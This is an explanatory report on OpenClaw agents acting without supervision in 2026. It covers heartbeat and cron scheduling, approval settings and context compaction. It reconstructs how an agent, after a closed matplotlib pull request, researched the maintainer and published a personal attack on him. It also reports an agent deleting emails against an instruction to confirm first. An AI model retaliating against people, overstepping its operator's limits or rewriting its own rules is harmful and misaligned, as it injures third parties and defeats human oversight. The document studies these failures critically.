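# OpenClaw agents acting unsupervised on the open web in 2026, and how their actions were traced

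## How a self-hosted agent comes to act without its operator

OpenClaw is free, open-source software that lets a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) use a person's messaging apps, files, web browser and online accounts. People install it on a home computer or a rented server and ask it in ordinary language to do tasks such as sorting an inbox, moving a meeting or fixing a bug. Here, an *agent* is one running installation of such software, with its own settings, memory and accounts, and its *operator* is the person who installs and runs it.

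In 2026, several OpenClaw agents did things in public that their operators said they had not asked for. These ranged from publishing an attack on a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a Python plotting library, to changing other people's bookings. *Tracing* such an act, or working out what led to it, is hard, largely because of how the software works.

OpenClaw appeared in late 2025 and changed its name several times within weeks. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2025), a documentation page dated 26 December, already describes its recurring wake-up timer. The 2 January revision of *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026) uses the name Clawdis, and the 4 January revision uses Clawdbot. The next name was Moltbot. The name OpenClaw entered the documentation on 30 January, according to the revision history of OpenClaw's *Compaction* (2026).

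### How one action comes about

The centre of every installation is the *gateway*, a program that runs around the clock on the operator's machine. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, analysed a February 2026 version of the software to learn what an investigator could recover from it. They describe the gateway as receiving messages from services such as Telegram, WhatsApp and Slack, passing each one to the right agent, and running the tools that the agent calls. The gateway exchanges text with a language model, which usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or Google.

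An agent does nothing until something wakes it. This can be a message from the operator or from anyone else the channel's settings allow. Two other triggers need no message. A *heartbeat* is a recurring timer that wakes the agent to check for things to do. A *cron job*, named after the Unix scheduling program, is a task scheduled for a set time or interval.

The heartbeat is a timer that, according to the OpenClaw documentation from spring 2026, fires every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with certain kinds of Anthropic login. Each time, the gateway sends the model a standing prompt to read HEARTBEAT.md, a short checklist, if that file exists, and follow it strictly. Under the same prompt, the model should also leave old tasks from earlier chats alone and answer with a set code word if nothing needs attention. If the file holds only blank lines and headings, the software skips the run.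 If the file is missing, the run goes ahead and the model chooses what to do, so deleting the checklist does not switch the heartbeat off.

The operator may not hear about any of this. By default, the software does not send heartbeat output to any outside channel. It also discards any reply that begins or ends with the code word and has at most 300 other characters. Each heartbeat is a full turn in which the agent can use its tools, so it could act and then report that nothing needed attention.

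| What wakes the agent | Where the instruction comes from | Does the model see the earlier conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Operator, or another person with access to the channel | Yes |
| Heartbeat | Standing prompt, plus HEARTBEAT.md if it exists | Yes, unless the operator sets heartbeats to start afresh |
| Cron job in the main session | Text stored with the job | Yes |
| Isolated cron job | Text stored with the job | No |

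After the wake-up, the gateway assembles one long text for the model: standing rules from files on the machine, notes from memory, any conversation from the session, and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns either a reply or a *tool call*, a structured request with the name of a tool and the details it needs, such as a command to run or a web page to open. The gateway carries out the call, adds the result to the text and sends the full text back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a reply.

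An agent affects other people through its tools. It can send email from the operator's mailbox, click through web pages in a browser, or run a command that posts a comment under a code-hosting account. It can also start *subagents*, short-lived helpers that take on part of a job under the main agent's authority. One wake-up can lead to a long series of actions, and the operator's message, if there was one, comes only at the start.

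### The files that steer an agent, and the approval step

Much of what people would call an agent's character is stored in plain text files in a folder called the workspace. SOUL.md sets out the agent's personality and safety limits. USER.md records what the agent has learned about the operator, such as time zone and current projects. The agent's memory is kept in a curated MEMORY.md, which the software includes in the model's standing instructions, and in a dated log for each day. AGENTS.md contains an instruction to read the two most recent daily logs when a session starts.

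The operator can change any of these files in a text editor, and the agent can change them with the file tools it uses for any other document. Gruber and Hilgert note that the agent deletes one of its set-up files after installation. According to the OpenClaw documentation, the agent edits HEARTBEAT.md when the operator asks. The documentation also includes a suggested line for the standing prompt that would let the agent replace a stale checklist without being asked. Either the operator or the agent may therefore have written a given rule in the workspace, and the file alone may not show which.

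OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes how ordinary scheduled jobs replaced the separate heartbeat mechanism. Setup now creates one such job, the "Proactive check", which normally runs every 30 minutes, and the software no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md at runtime. Anyone examining an agent's files therefore needs to know which version it was running at the time.

Gruber and Hilgert describe an approval manager that holds a high-risk tool call until the operator explicitly approves it. Two settings in OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* control this for commands on the operator's machine. The first sets whether the agent may run no commands, only those on a list, or any command. The second sets whether the operator gets a prompt for no commands, only those not on the list, or every command. If a prompt is required but the software can't reach the operator, it blocks the command by default.

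This safeguard is useful but partial. It covers only commands, so a post that the agent writes by clicking through a website in its browser does not have to pass through it.

### How supervision lapses

The simplest lapse in oversight is waiving approval, which an operator can do just by keeping the default settings. The defaults in OpenClaw's current documentation let the agent run any command on the host machine without showing a prompt. The project calls this "YOLO mode", and it was already the default in the May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*. The default for a fresh installation in February is less clear, so an operator's own settings are better evidence for incidents that month.

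Operators who set stricter controls can still remove them one approval at a time. When a scheduled job needs approval for a command, the run waits for an answer. According to OpenClaw's *Automation payloads*, choosing "Always allow" creates a standing grant, and later runs of the job go ahead without a prompt.

Supervision also lapses when the agent schedules its own work. OpenClaw's scheduler, described in *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)*, runs inside the gateway, saves jobs to disk so that they survive a restart, and accepts new jobs through a tool call from the agent. While doing one task, an agent can therefore create a job that runs it again every morning. An isolated job starts without the earlier conversation, so a warning that the operator typed into the chat will be missing unless somebody also put it into the job or a workspace file.

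OpenClaw's current documentation describes these runs as "explicitly unattended: no one is present to clarify or approve". The agent's final reply is supposed to be the finished work rather than a plan or a request for input. This suits a morning news summary better than a task that involves other people, where the agent might need to ask the operator a question.

The project has since added a check for a common case, repeated requests. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, an agent that notices one offers to schedule the task, restates it in plain words, and creates the job only after the operator confirms. This helps, though the check appears to rely on the model's prompt rather than enforcement by the scheduler.

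The remaining lapse is the hardest for an operator to foresee. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation nears that limit, OpenClaw replaces the older messages with a summary and keeps the recent ones intact, which is called *context compaction*. The full history stays on disk, but the model no longer receives the older messages. According to the current OpenClaw documentation, compaction is on by default, and the built-in method summarizes all the older history in a single request to the model, however long that history is.

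An operator might write "ask me before you delete anything" at the start of a session that runs to thousands of lines. If the summary of that session omits the instruction, the model continues as though the operator had never written it. The software reminds the agent to save important notes to its memory files before the summary is written, but this protects the instruction only if the model identifies it as important. A rule in SOUL.md is safer because the gateway supplies that file separately from the conversation.

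In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment researcher at Meta, watched her agent delete emails in bulk, although she had told it to confirm with her before acting. She said compaction had dropped the instruction. She had to run to the computer to stop the agent, and the damage was limited to her mailbox.

### What tracing has to establish

Yue knew at once which agent had done it and what instructions she had given it. Strangers affected by an agent's actions have to establish separately whether an agent was responsible, whose agent it was, and whether it was told to do what it did.

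An outsider who sees a post, an email or a cancelled booking may not know whether an agent was responsible. The wording of a message is weak evidence, because people can paste in a chatbot's text or imitate one, and some will have reason to blame a bot for their own actions. Better evidence is conduct that a person would struggle to keep up by hand, such as activity at all hours of the day, or the technical features by which a website can recognise an automated browser.

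Proof that software wrote a post does not identify the software's operator. OpenClaw runs on its operators' own machines, so no single host has a list of who runs which agent. The records that link an agent to a person come from signing up or paying for services, and include an email address, a payment card, or an account with the model's supplier. Outsiders can rarely see these records, so they often depend on the operator coming forward.

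Evidence of whether the operator told the agent to act comes from their exchanges, and most of it is on the operator's machine, in session transcripts and workspace files. Gruber and Hilgert see the central problem as the gap between what the agent did and what the user "requested, knew, or intended". They sort actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those the agent initiated itself, and those that cannot be classified.

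Ambiguous instructions are likely to cause the most trouble. An operator who writes "clear my Friday" has neither asked the agent to cancel a dinner that someone else arranged nor forbidden it. The records can also be ambiguous. The gateway sends the heartbeat's standing prompt to the model as a user message, so an entry with that label does not prove that a person typed anything. An investigator cannot settle the matter by rerunning the agent with the same inputs because, as Gruber and Hilgert stress, it may behave differently.

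Answering one question does not answer the others, most clearly when an agent works through its operator's own account, because outsiders then see the agent's actions as the operator's. A website checks a password, an access token or a login cookie, none of which shows whether a person or a program is using it. An email from the operator's mailbox carries the operator's name, and an agent on a home computer may well reach the site over the operator's usual internet connection.

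When an agent uses its operator's account, recipients may blame an operator who knew nothing about the message, and an operator who did give the order can claim that the agent acted alone. Giving the agent a separate account removes this particular confusion, but a profile that openly belongs to a bot may still offer no clue to the person behind it. That is how the matplotlib incident appeared to the first people it reached.

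## The attack on a matplotlib maintainer, from the public record

Matplotlib's volunteer maintainers work on GitHub, a website where projects store their code and discuss changes to it. Anyone with an account can propose a change by opening a *pull request*, which a maintainer may accept or close. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun, which signed as MJ Rathbun, opened a pull request. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, closed it, and in response the account publicly attacked him by name. Nearly all of this happened on public web pages, so the case shows fairly well how much an outsider can learn from account records alone.

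### From pull request to apology

Matplotlib keeps a public list of *issues*, short write-ups of bugs and possible improvements. Issue 31130 was a suggestion for a small change, a faster way of joining arrays of numbers. In his blog post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which has the same title as Shambaugh's own account, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the project had labelled it "Good first issue". The crabby-rathbun account offered a solution in pull request 31132.

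The change replaced `column_stack` with `vstack`, another function from NumPy, Python's standard library for numerical work. To make a table of points from a list of x-coordinates and a list of y-coordinates, `column_stack` writes the values into memory alternately, x then y. `vstack` copies each list as a block, and a further step swaps the table's rows and columns without copying the data again. Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent's own log of the day, gives timings of 20.63 microseconds for the old method and 13.18 for the new one. It calls this a 36% speed-up, but 36% is the reduction in running time, which makes the operation about 57% faster.

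Shambaugh closed the request with a two-sentence comment. According to the blogger DeepakNess's copy, it began "Per your website you are an OpenClaw AI agent" and explained that the issue was for human contributors. The account replied in the same thread about 30 minutes later, by DeepakNess's estimate. The reply linked to a blog post about Shambaugh's "gatekeeping behavior", titled *Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story*, and ended, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

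According to the agent's log, two hours passed between the code submission and the public quarrel. In that time the agent looked up Shambaugh's past contributions, wrote and published the post, and commented in the thread. Its first link was in the wrong format, so it deleted the comment and posted a corrected one. Copies saved by other people support this, since the link DeepakNess copied lacks the date and ".html" ending found in the one Willison copied. The detail is minor, but it is one of the few points where an outsider can check the agent's account of its conduct against a record someone else saved.

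The dates are more certain than the times of day. The attack post's URL includes the date 11 February 2026, and the log has the same date. If the log is right about the two hours, the agent opened the pull request on 11 February or late the evening before. The blog lists both the log and a later post at midnight, so its timestamps can't be used to order events within a day.

Shambaugh replied in the thread that a public post accusing a maintainer of prejudice was "a wholly inappropriate response to having a PR closed". He wrote that such personal attacks would normally bring an immediate ban, but that he was holding off to see how an unfamiliar situation would develop. He added that a contributor who disagreed with a decision could have asked for an explanation.

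The agent had apologized by 12 February, when Willison mentioned the apology. In *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, it acknowledged breaking the project's code of conduct, and it apologized to Shambaugh in the thread for making its response personal. It kept working on other projects. In Rathbun's *Week Two* (2026), dated 13 February, the agent described scanning GitHub every hour for small jobs in scientific Python projects and checking its open pull requests every 30 minutes. It also wrote, "The matplotlib situation taught me a lot about boundaries". Shambaugh later reported that the agent's operator had left it running for six days after the attack.

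The apology is poor evidence that anyone had stepped in. A language model can write an apology in response to criticism as easily as it wrote the accusation, and the published routine shows no sign of a pause.

### What the attack post argued

The agent's opening lines, quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, said Shambaugh closed the pull request because he had decided that "AI agents aren't welcome contributors". The rest accused him of hypocrisy. The agent had searched matplotlib's records for Shambaugh's contributions and found at least seven accepted pull requests that improved performance, including one that produced a 25% speed-up. It argued that the project had accepted his 25% improvement, but he had rejected a 36% improvement because of who submitted it.

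The post then turned to Shambaugh's motive, which Rathbun summarized in the log as "This is ego and insecurity, not project protection". Shambaugh objected to this part most strongly. In his first blog post on the affair, he complained that the agent had speculated about his psychology and had searched elsewhere online for personal information about him, which it used to argue that he was "better than this". He also wrote, in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, that the attack used the language of oppression. It described an ordinary administrative decision as discrimination.

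The log uses blunter language than the post. One section is headed "Counterattack", and a note above the search commands reads "Research the target". The listed lessons include "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". The planned next steps were to watch whether Shambaugh responded, consider appealing to the other maintainers, and keep a file of future incidents to support "AI contributor rights".

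What the agent wrote isn't a reliable record of why it acted, because a model writing about a quarrel tends to write in the style of one, even when it gives its reasons. The commands are better evidence. They show searches of Shambaugh's history that are consistent with the content of the post.

Some of the post was accurate, which probably helped it to persuade people. Shambaugh does write performance improvements, and his closing comment gave no technical objection to the code. The post left out the reason for the rule and the origin of the task. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the second in a series of posts on his blog, that he had found this improvement himself. He wrote up the issue, described the solution and ran the benchmarks, which took him longer than making the change would have. He then left the change for a beginner to make, which suggests that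 he wasn't trying to keep such work to himself.

The timings also seem to have been Shambaugh's. An anonymous forum commenter, nimble, pointed out that the figures in the pull request came from the original issue, which agrees with Shambaugh's statement that he did the benchmarking. If so, Shambaugh himself had measured the 36% that the agent contrasted with his 25%. The agent did some work of its own, since the log contains a reference to a script to check where the replacement was safe. But nimble also counted four changed files in the pull request, although its description listed three.

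Shambaugh's first post went further and accused the agent of presenting hallucinated details as truth. A language model hallucinates when it generates false statements as if they were fact. The omissions and the guesses about motive were more misleading, though, because a reader could check every number in the agent's post and still misunderstand what had happened.

### Matplotlib's rule, and the value of the code

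The pull request conflicted with two policies. Matplotlib required a *human in the loop* for new code, meaning a person who takes part in the contribution and can show that they understand the changes. Shambaugh says the rule exists because of the burden on volunteer maintainers, who have to read every submission. Coding agents can produce plausible changes much faster than volunteers can review them.

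The other policy concerned beginners. Good first issues are meant to teach new programmers how a project works through a low-stakes task with a real result and help from maintainers. Maintainers put more effort into such an issue than it saves them, hoping to gain a contributor who stays. Shambaugh considers that effort "wasted on ephemeral AI agents".

Matplotlib's *Contributing guide*, as published in June 2026, lists among its unacceptable uses bots and agents that open issues or pull requests, or that comment on GitHub or the project's forum. It also says maintainers will close AI-generated pull requests on good first issues. People may still use AI to understand existing code, get ideas for a solution or translate their comments, and the form for new pull requests asks them to disclose any use. The guide may have read differently in February, when the quarrel took place. Shambaugh told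 the agent in the thread, though, that it could have learned why its pull request was unwelcome from the project's public guidelines, or just from the comments on the issue.

A disclosure rule works only if contributors are honest. Shambaugh could close the pull request quickly because the agent's website identified it as an AI agent. If the same code had come from an account with an ordinary name and a plain profile, he would have had to judge from its style whether an agent wrote it.

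The code change saved about seven millionths of a second per call in the benchmark. In later discussion, the maintainers concluded that the gain was "too fragile / machine-specific" to be worth the effort, and Shambaugh says they would not have merged the change anyway.

A reader called John, commenting under Shambaugh's post, saw a contradiction here. He argued that if the change was worthless, a human beginner would have wasted time on it too, and that Shambaugh could have avoided the affair by rejecting it on technical grounds. His point about beginners is fair, because the issue was a weaker starter task than its author had thought. But the maintainers reached their technical verdict only after Shambaugh had closed the request, and his reason at the time was that the issue was reserved for newcomers.

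### How readers and the press took it

Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, but he did not count them systematically. Commenters are not typical of readers, and he could not know which discussions he had missed.

Shambaugh noticed that these commenters generally sympathized with the agent where somebody had linked directly to its blog, and less often where people had read his account or the full GitHub thread. That makes sense, given what the blog left out, but it may also reflect which websites linked to which page. He did not blame the readers. He called the attack post well crafted and emotionally compelling, and pointed out that nobody has time to look into every claim they come across.

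On Friday 13 February the technology site Ars Technica published an article about the case that attributed several quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. One of them warned that inaccurate material from AI agents can become part of a lasting public record. Ars Technica had not contacted him. His blog was set up to block AI programs, so he guessed that somebody had asked a chatbot to collect quotations and that the chatbot, unable to open the page, had made up plausible ones.

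In its *Editor's Note* (2026), dated 15 February, Ars Technica admitted that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations, which the site had "attributed to a source who did not say them". The editors called this a serious failure of their standards and said a review of recent work had found no other cases. Reports differ on when the article came down. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* puts it two days after publication. According to a message from an Ars Technica staff member, which a reader copied into the comments under Shambaugh's second post, the site pulled the story on the Friday afternoon itself. The message is closer to the event and fits with an explanation that followed on the Sunday. Ars Technica later dismissed the reporter, as Futurism confirmed in *Drawing Lines*.

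A person who relied on press coverage that Friday could have mistaken invented quotes for Shambaugh's own words. The pull request thread, the agent's posts and Shambaugh's blog are better sources for reconstructing the case, even though each comes from a party to the dispute.

Shambaugh could complain to Ars Technica about its error, and within days an editor withdrew the article and took responsibility for it. He had no such person to approach about the attack post.

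### What pointed to an agent, and what remained unknown

Shambaugh treated the account as an agent from his first comment, citing its website as his reason. However, the version of *About MJ Rathbun* stored in April 2026 does not mention OpenClaw or describe its author as an AI. In it, Rathbun claims to be "a scientific programmer" with expertise in five programming languages and mentions a plan to earn cryptocurrency to pay for computing services. Either somebody had changed the page by April or Shambaugh had read the disclosure elsewhere on the site. His comment closing the request is therefore the main evidence of what the website contained before the quarrel. The later evidence is clearer, because in the log of 11 February Rathbun writes that Shambaugh closed the request "because I'm an AI agent".

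Rathbun's GitHub profile also suggested that the account was running on OpenClaw, which uses a lobster as its emblem and "The lobster way" as a slogan. On 12 February, the profile had crab symbols beside the name, a motto about "pinching bugs" and a "Crustacean Fact of the Day". It also listed a copy of OpenClaw's source code among the account's projects. Willison found the crustaceans suspicious and thought the account appeared to be running on OpenClaw.

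Emblems are easy to copy, but the link between the blog and the code is much harder to fake. The profile lists the MJ Rathbun website's files as one of the account's projects, and GitHub publishes that site at an address that begins with the account's name. Publishing there requires access to the account. The same account therefore submitted the code, published the attack and posted the link in the thread, which rules out an unconnected prankster who had seen the closure.

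The way the account worked also fits OpenClaw. The log lists commands for GitHub's command-line program, and running commands is one of the main things an OpenClaw agent does. The half-hourly checks described on 13 February match the default interval of OpenClaw's heartbeat. One of these checks could have found the closed pull request and prompted the reply about half an hour later, but this is only a possibility. The routine comes from the agent's own description, the interval comes from a blogger's estimate, and a person who had just received a notification could have replied as quickly with a chatbot's help. Shambaugh asked for someone to plot the account's active hours, and a 59-hour record of its activity later became available.

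There was good reason not to assume that an account labelled as an AI agent was run by one. 404 Media, which called MJ Rathbun "the alleged AI agent", had found "a huge amount of clearly human activity" presented as the work of AI on Moltbook, a social network for OpenClaw agents that opened early in 2026. People had been pretending to be bots for attention or for fun.

The account's AI label is more believable here than it would be on Moltbook. The account had the label before any quarrel could attract an audience, and it lost its pull request by being open about being an AI. When Shambaugh called it an AI agent, the account attacked the rule in its reply but did not dispute the description. Shambaugh considered it self-evident that an AI had generated and uploaded the text, and together these signs make that very likely.

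Neither the profile nor the "About" page names a person behind the account, and the "About" page adds that MJ Rathbun has no public social media profiles. In his reply in the thread, Shambaugh had placed responsibility for an agent's conduct on "whoever deployed it". Nobody had claimed the agent when he wrote his second post, although somebody later did so anonymously.

These pages also did not show whether the operator had asked for the attack. Shambaugh's summary describes the agent as having acted "autonomously", but he was more careful in the body of his second post. He thought it entirely possible that a person had requested the attack or had put an instruction to retaliate in the agent's SOUL.md file. He argued that the behaviour could also have grown out of a harmless description of a helpful coding specialist. He saw little practical difference between the two, since in both cases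 the software had not refused to write and publish the piece.

That may be true for the person under attack, but not for anyone deciding whom to blame, or whether the remedy is a better-behaved model or a penalty for the operator. The security writer Bruce Schneier reposted Shambaugh's summary on his blog as *Malicious AI* (2026), and a reader, Daniel Feenberg, replied that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. He was right on the evidence then public, because an operator could have typed a request for an angry reply into a messaging app and the record on GitHub would have looked the same.

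## Who was behind the matplotlib post

Before anyone came forward, people questioned the agent itself. Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026), a 13 February summary of the public evidence, includes several of the agent's replies on GitHub. The account told one person that it was "an AI assistant run via OpenClaw, not a human", and wrote elsewhere that a human operator managed its tools. When somebody asked for its SOUL.md, it declined, saying the file was in an OpenClaw workspace and not on GitHub. The news site The Register emailed an address connected with the account and got no reply.

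These answers are weak evidence. A language model can describe an operator inaccurately, and a person posing as an agent would have given much the same answers. The account's pattern of activity was harder to fake.

### Fifty-nine hours of activity

Robert Lehmann responded to Shambaugh's call for help by sharing a spreadsheet that showed how to chart the account's activity. Shambaugh used the same method to collect a fuller set of GitHub data, which he published. He found that the account had worked continuously for 59 hours, from the evening of Tuesday 10 February to the morning of Friday 13 February, at regular intervals day and night. The attack post came 8 hours in, which places it in the night or early morning of Wednesday 11 February, consistent with the date in its web address.

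The account was active at regular intervals for two and a half days, with no break for sleep. One person wouldn't work that way, and although several people taking turns could, an OpenClaw agent with a few scheduled jobs does so routinely. The data are therefore good evidence that software was running the account. Shambaugh made the stronger claim that they are also good evidence that the agent "was acting autonomously at the time".

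That step is harder to justify because GitHub's data do not include the operator's messages to the agent, so an order typed in the eighth hour would not appear there. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, raised this objection, asking how activity before and after the post could show that no human wrote it.

Weiss (2026) interviewed Shambaugh on 9 March for *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, an article in a magazine read by actuaries. Shambaugh accepted that someone could have steered the agent for part of the time, but clearly not for all of it. By his account, the attack took up only one or two of the 59 hours, so a single message in that time would have been enough to direct it.

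Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, which might have hinted at when a human was awake. But much of the activity was in response to other people, so he thought the plot mostly showed when American GitHub users were online.

Another hint of an operator came from a comment the agent left on its own website's GitHub project. It wrote that, after the matplotlib quarrel, it had received guidance to settle issues with maintainers and not to "waste tokens arguing" (tokens are the units of text that model providers charge for). But in the same comment, the agent named itself as the one that had deployed it and given the guidance. Shambaugh called the comment confused and advised readers not to put much stock in it. That was sounder than his later decision to list the agent's comments about the timing of the guidance as evidence that it had acted alone.

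### The operator's statement

In the same post, Shambaugh asked everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. He wanted the history of its SOUL.md and was willing to let the operator stay anonymous. Because anyone could claim the agent, he asked the operator to prove ownership by sending him a unique key and then posting it from one of the agent's accounts.

Shambaugh reported that by 17 February someone had come forward anonymously as the agent's operator, in a post on the agent's blog. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. It ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the operator's personal data, and had its own accounts. It switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it was doing.

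A commenter on Hacker News saw a double standard in this, because the operator had protected only themselves from the agent. The set-up also split the evidence between providers, each of which would hold only part of the text sent to and from the agent. In his account, Shambaugh does not identify the model that wrote the attack.

The operator had told the agent to find bugs in scientific projects, fix them and open pull requests. The agent was to create and manage its own cron jobs for almost everything, including checking for mentions on GitHub and responding to issues. The operator also told it to blog often about its work and its interactions on GitHub, so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages.

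Most of the operator's messages were short questions, such as "any blog updates?" When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering an attack on Shambaugh or reading the post before it went online. The operator wrote that when the agent reported the bad reaction, they told it only that "you should act more professional". They described their whole involvement as replies of five to ten words with minimal supervision.

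If this is true, nobody asked for a personal attack. However, the operator had told the agent to answer comments by itself and to write publicly about its dealings with projects, and a blog post about a rejected pull request was well within those instructions. Of Gruber and Hilgert's categories, an action derived from an ambiguous instruction seems to fit better than one the agent started entirely by itself.

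The operator may also have known about the quarrel without ordering the post. The agent evidently reported comments often enough for the operator to have a stock answer, "you respond". If the agent reported Shambaugh's closing comment that night and the operator gave that answer, the operator would have helped to set off the post without knowing what it would contain.

The operator's published wording is puzzling in at least two places. Between two denials, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Taken literally, this is a confession, but the denials around it make a missing "not" more likely. 12 Grams of Carbon's newsletter article *Tech Things* also quotes the operator as writing that in the beginning "I didn't connect it to moltbook". But in a passage that a reader copied to Hacker News, the operator wrote that they had connected it early on, which agrees with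 Shambaugh's summary. These are probably slips made in a hurry, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on any single phrase.

Shambaugh doesn't mention anyone posting the key he had asked for, either in his post about the statement or in his March interview, and he continued to call the operator "unverifiable". The statement's publication on the agent's blog is some evidence that it came from the operator, because posting there requires access to the agent's accounts. The account also became inactive afterwards, as the operator had said it would.

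This shows who controlled the account in mid-February, but not whether the writer had set up the agent or was telling the truth. A Hacker News commenter pointed out that an agent could have written the statement too. If a person did write it, then a person was able to publish on the blog, which does not support the claim that the agent acted alone.

The operator apologized to Shambaugh "if" the experiment had harmed him, which several Hacker News commenters did not consider an apology. Shambaugh asked the operator to stop the agent, and the operator agreed. According to a farewell note that a reader copied to Hacker News, the last day of activity would be 17 February and the operator would permanently delete the virtual machine.

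Shambaugh had asked GitHub not to delete the account, to preserve the public record. Private records, including any session transcripts of what the operator had typed, were on the machine. If the operator did delete those private records, the best evidence for or against their story is probably gone.

### Who wrote SOUL.md

The operator published the agent's SOUL.md along with the statement. The file opens by describing the agent as a "scientific programming God", then calls for strong opinions, short answers, humour and some swearing. The section "Don't stand down" tells the agent to push back when it is right and not to let humans or other AIs "bully or intimidate" it. "The Only Real Rule" forbids being an asshole or leaking private information, and declares everything else "fair game".

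Shambaugh linked to a line-by-line comparison of this agent's file with the default that comes with OpenClaw. The default already includes instructions for the agent to modify the file, so the closing line, "This file is yours to evolve", isn't evidence that the operator was trying to create an unstable agent. Somebody did add the scientific role and the talk of gods for this agent, since OpenClaw supplies the same default to everyone, but the comparison doesn't show who.

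Shambaugh considered two explanations. In the first, the operator wrote the file more or less as published, and the attack was a predictable result of carelessness. In the second, the agent gradually rewrote its own character, influenced by its starting instructions and what it read online.

Spelling mistakes suggest that a human wrote at least part of the file. Shambaugh pointed to "Your a scientific programming God!" and a sentence about supporting the "1st ammendment", because language models seldom make such mistakes. He thought many of the other lines read like a model's writing.

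The operator's account suggests that the agent edited its own file. According to the extract in 12 Grams of Carbon, the file "has evolved over time by MJ Rathbun". The operator could not tell which model had introduced or modified two of its lines, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", and assumed that some of the changes to the file came from Moltbook.

The operator could not explain where the "Champion Free Speech" line came from, yet it is one of the two lines that look most human, because the sentence after that phrase contains the misspelling "ammendment". The agent may have copied the operator's spelling from a chat message, or the operator may have forgotten writing the line. The operator also had a reason to play down their part, as Shambaugh noted.

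Another difficulty is that the file includes an instruction to tell the user about any change to it. If the agent did so, it notified the operator of each edit, and the operator either ignored or forgot the notices. A Hacker News reader found it odd that someone running an experiment had not tracked changes to the configuration.

The agent's blog has a second copy of the file, in a post titled *My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out*. Shambaugh reported that it matched the operator's version except for several missing lines at the end, and he treated the match as support for the operator's story. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the operator had access to the blog and could have supplied both copies.

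Dated earlier versions of the file would show who wrote which lines. Shambaugh asked for them before the statement appeared, and afterwards he asked the operator which lines the file had started with. When he wrote up the case, he still treated the question as open.

Readers also disagreed about how much the file explains. 12 Grams of Carbon called it "a very tame configuration", but allowed that the lines about free speech and being a god may have triggered the agent's behavior. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It plainly described a character for the model to play and contained no jailbreak (a trick to get a model past its safety training).

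He told Weiss that the agent had not gone far outside its limits. He said that a model tends to stay in character, and that the internet has plenty of examples of opinionated people lashing out when crossed.

One Hacker News commenter thought the file was malicious because they read "You're not a chatbot" as an instruction to impersonate a human. The agent's behavior doesn't support this reading, since it told people who asked that it was an AI. Another commenter argued that calling out apparent discrimination is a human value that AI companies encourage in training, and that the agent's mistake was misreading why Shambaugh had closed the request. This would explain why a rule against being an asshole did not stop the post, because a model that mistook the closure for discrimination could have treated the post as justified.

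### Three explanations and their odds

After reading the statement, Shambaugh set out three explanations of how the attack came about and put a probability on each.

| Explanation | Odds | Evidence that Shambaugh listed for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the post without the operator ordering, reviewing or approving it | 75% | 59 hours of activity; research and long posts too quick for a person; AI writing style; the operator's denial; a SOUL.md that fits the behaviour; an apology and no further attacks |
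| The operator ordered the post, or saw it happening and approved it | 20% | An anonymous operator whose story may be invented; no logs beyond GitHub; the ability to send the agent messages during the 59 hours; the six-day delay; possible motives such as attention, ideology, trolling or profit |
| A person posed as an agent and wrote the post by hand or in an ordinary chatbot session | 5% | No earlier attack of this kind; signs that many "agents" on Moltbook were people |

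Shambaugh's 75% covers both versions of how SOUL.md came about, and he did not divide it between them. He thought the truth most likely lay somewhere in between. In that account, the operator wrote several lines, the agent added and changed others, and the resulting character was "primed for drama". He thought the operator then watched the reaction spread and was too interested in the experiment to stop it.

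These odds are the judgement of Shambaugh, the victim, who did not calculate them from anything. He knew the evidence better than almost anyone and tried to be fair to the operator, but he had already described the agent as autonomous in his first post, before he had the activity data or the statement.

Shambaugh's evidence is much better at ruling out a human impostor than at ruling out an order from the operator to write the post. An agent acting on a one-line request would also have searched his history, written a thousand words in a chatbot's style, published them from the command line and kept working through the night. The speed, the style and the 59 hours of activity support his low estimate of 5% for an impostor, but they can't explain why he thought the agent was nearly four times as likely to have acted alone as to have been directed by its operator.

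The evidence on whether the operator asked for the post is circumstantial. Shambaugh pointed out that there was little reason to expect a quarrel over a small pull request to go viral, and that the agent, unlike a troll, apologized and attacked nobody else. This makes it less likely that the operator wanted attention, but it is weaker evidence against an operator who was annoyed by the rejection, asked for a sharp reply, and regretted it when thousands of people read it.

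Shambaugh also took the attack post staying online after the apology as a sign that the operator was absent. It may not have stayed online, since according to Longterm Wiki the original post was removed or renamed by 13 February. Even if it did, the inference is doubtful, because the operator, by their own account, was answering the agent's messages about the reaction and could have taken the post down.

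The agent's posts and the operator's statement differ in style, though it is easy to overrate the difference. The posts are full of dashes, bold type, lists and short lead-in questions, while the statement rambles and has spelling mistakes. The posts also use straight apostrophes (U+0027), while the statement uses curly ones (U+2019), which suggested to Shambaugh that the operator had written it in a word processor and pasted it in.

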